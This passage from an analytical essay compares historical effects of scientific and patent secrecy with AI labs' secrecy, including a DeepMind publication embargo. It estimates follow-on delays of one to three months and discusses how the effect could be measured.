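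The studies differ on which followers lose the most. After 1914, scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, though they also published more to begin with. That would suggest secrecy hurts strong labs like DeepSeek most. But when Furman and colleagues compared new patent libraries with ones that had not yet opened, only young and small firms clearly benefited. Large firms may have had other ways to read patents, just as large AI labs can more easily hire people who know a rival's methods.

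The percentages can't be applied to AI, because a fall in papers or citations doesn't measure how much later a follower would match a model. The publication law is more useful because it affected waiting times. If AI developers responded in the same proportion as patent inventors, a six-month embargo on a paper, such as Google DeepMind's, would delay follow-on work by about one to three months. The fields differ enough that the true figure could easily fall outside this range.

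Difference-in-differences is hard to apply to the secrecy that followed GPT-4 because it affected all followers at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. DeepMind's embargo is more promising because it covers only "strategic" papers on generative AI. A researcher could compare how quickly other labs adopted methods from those papers and from DeepMind's other work, before and after the embargo began. But DeepMind chose the papers for their commercial value, much as wartime officials chose the most important patents. The researcher would also need to know when DeepMind had finished each paper.
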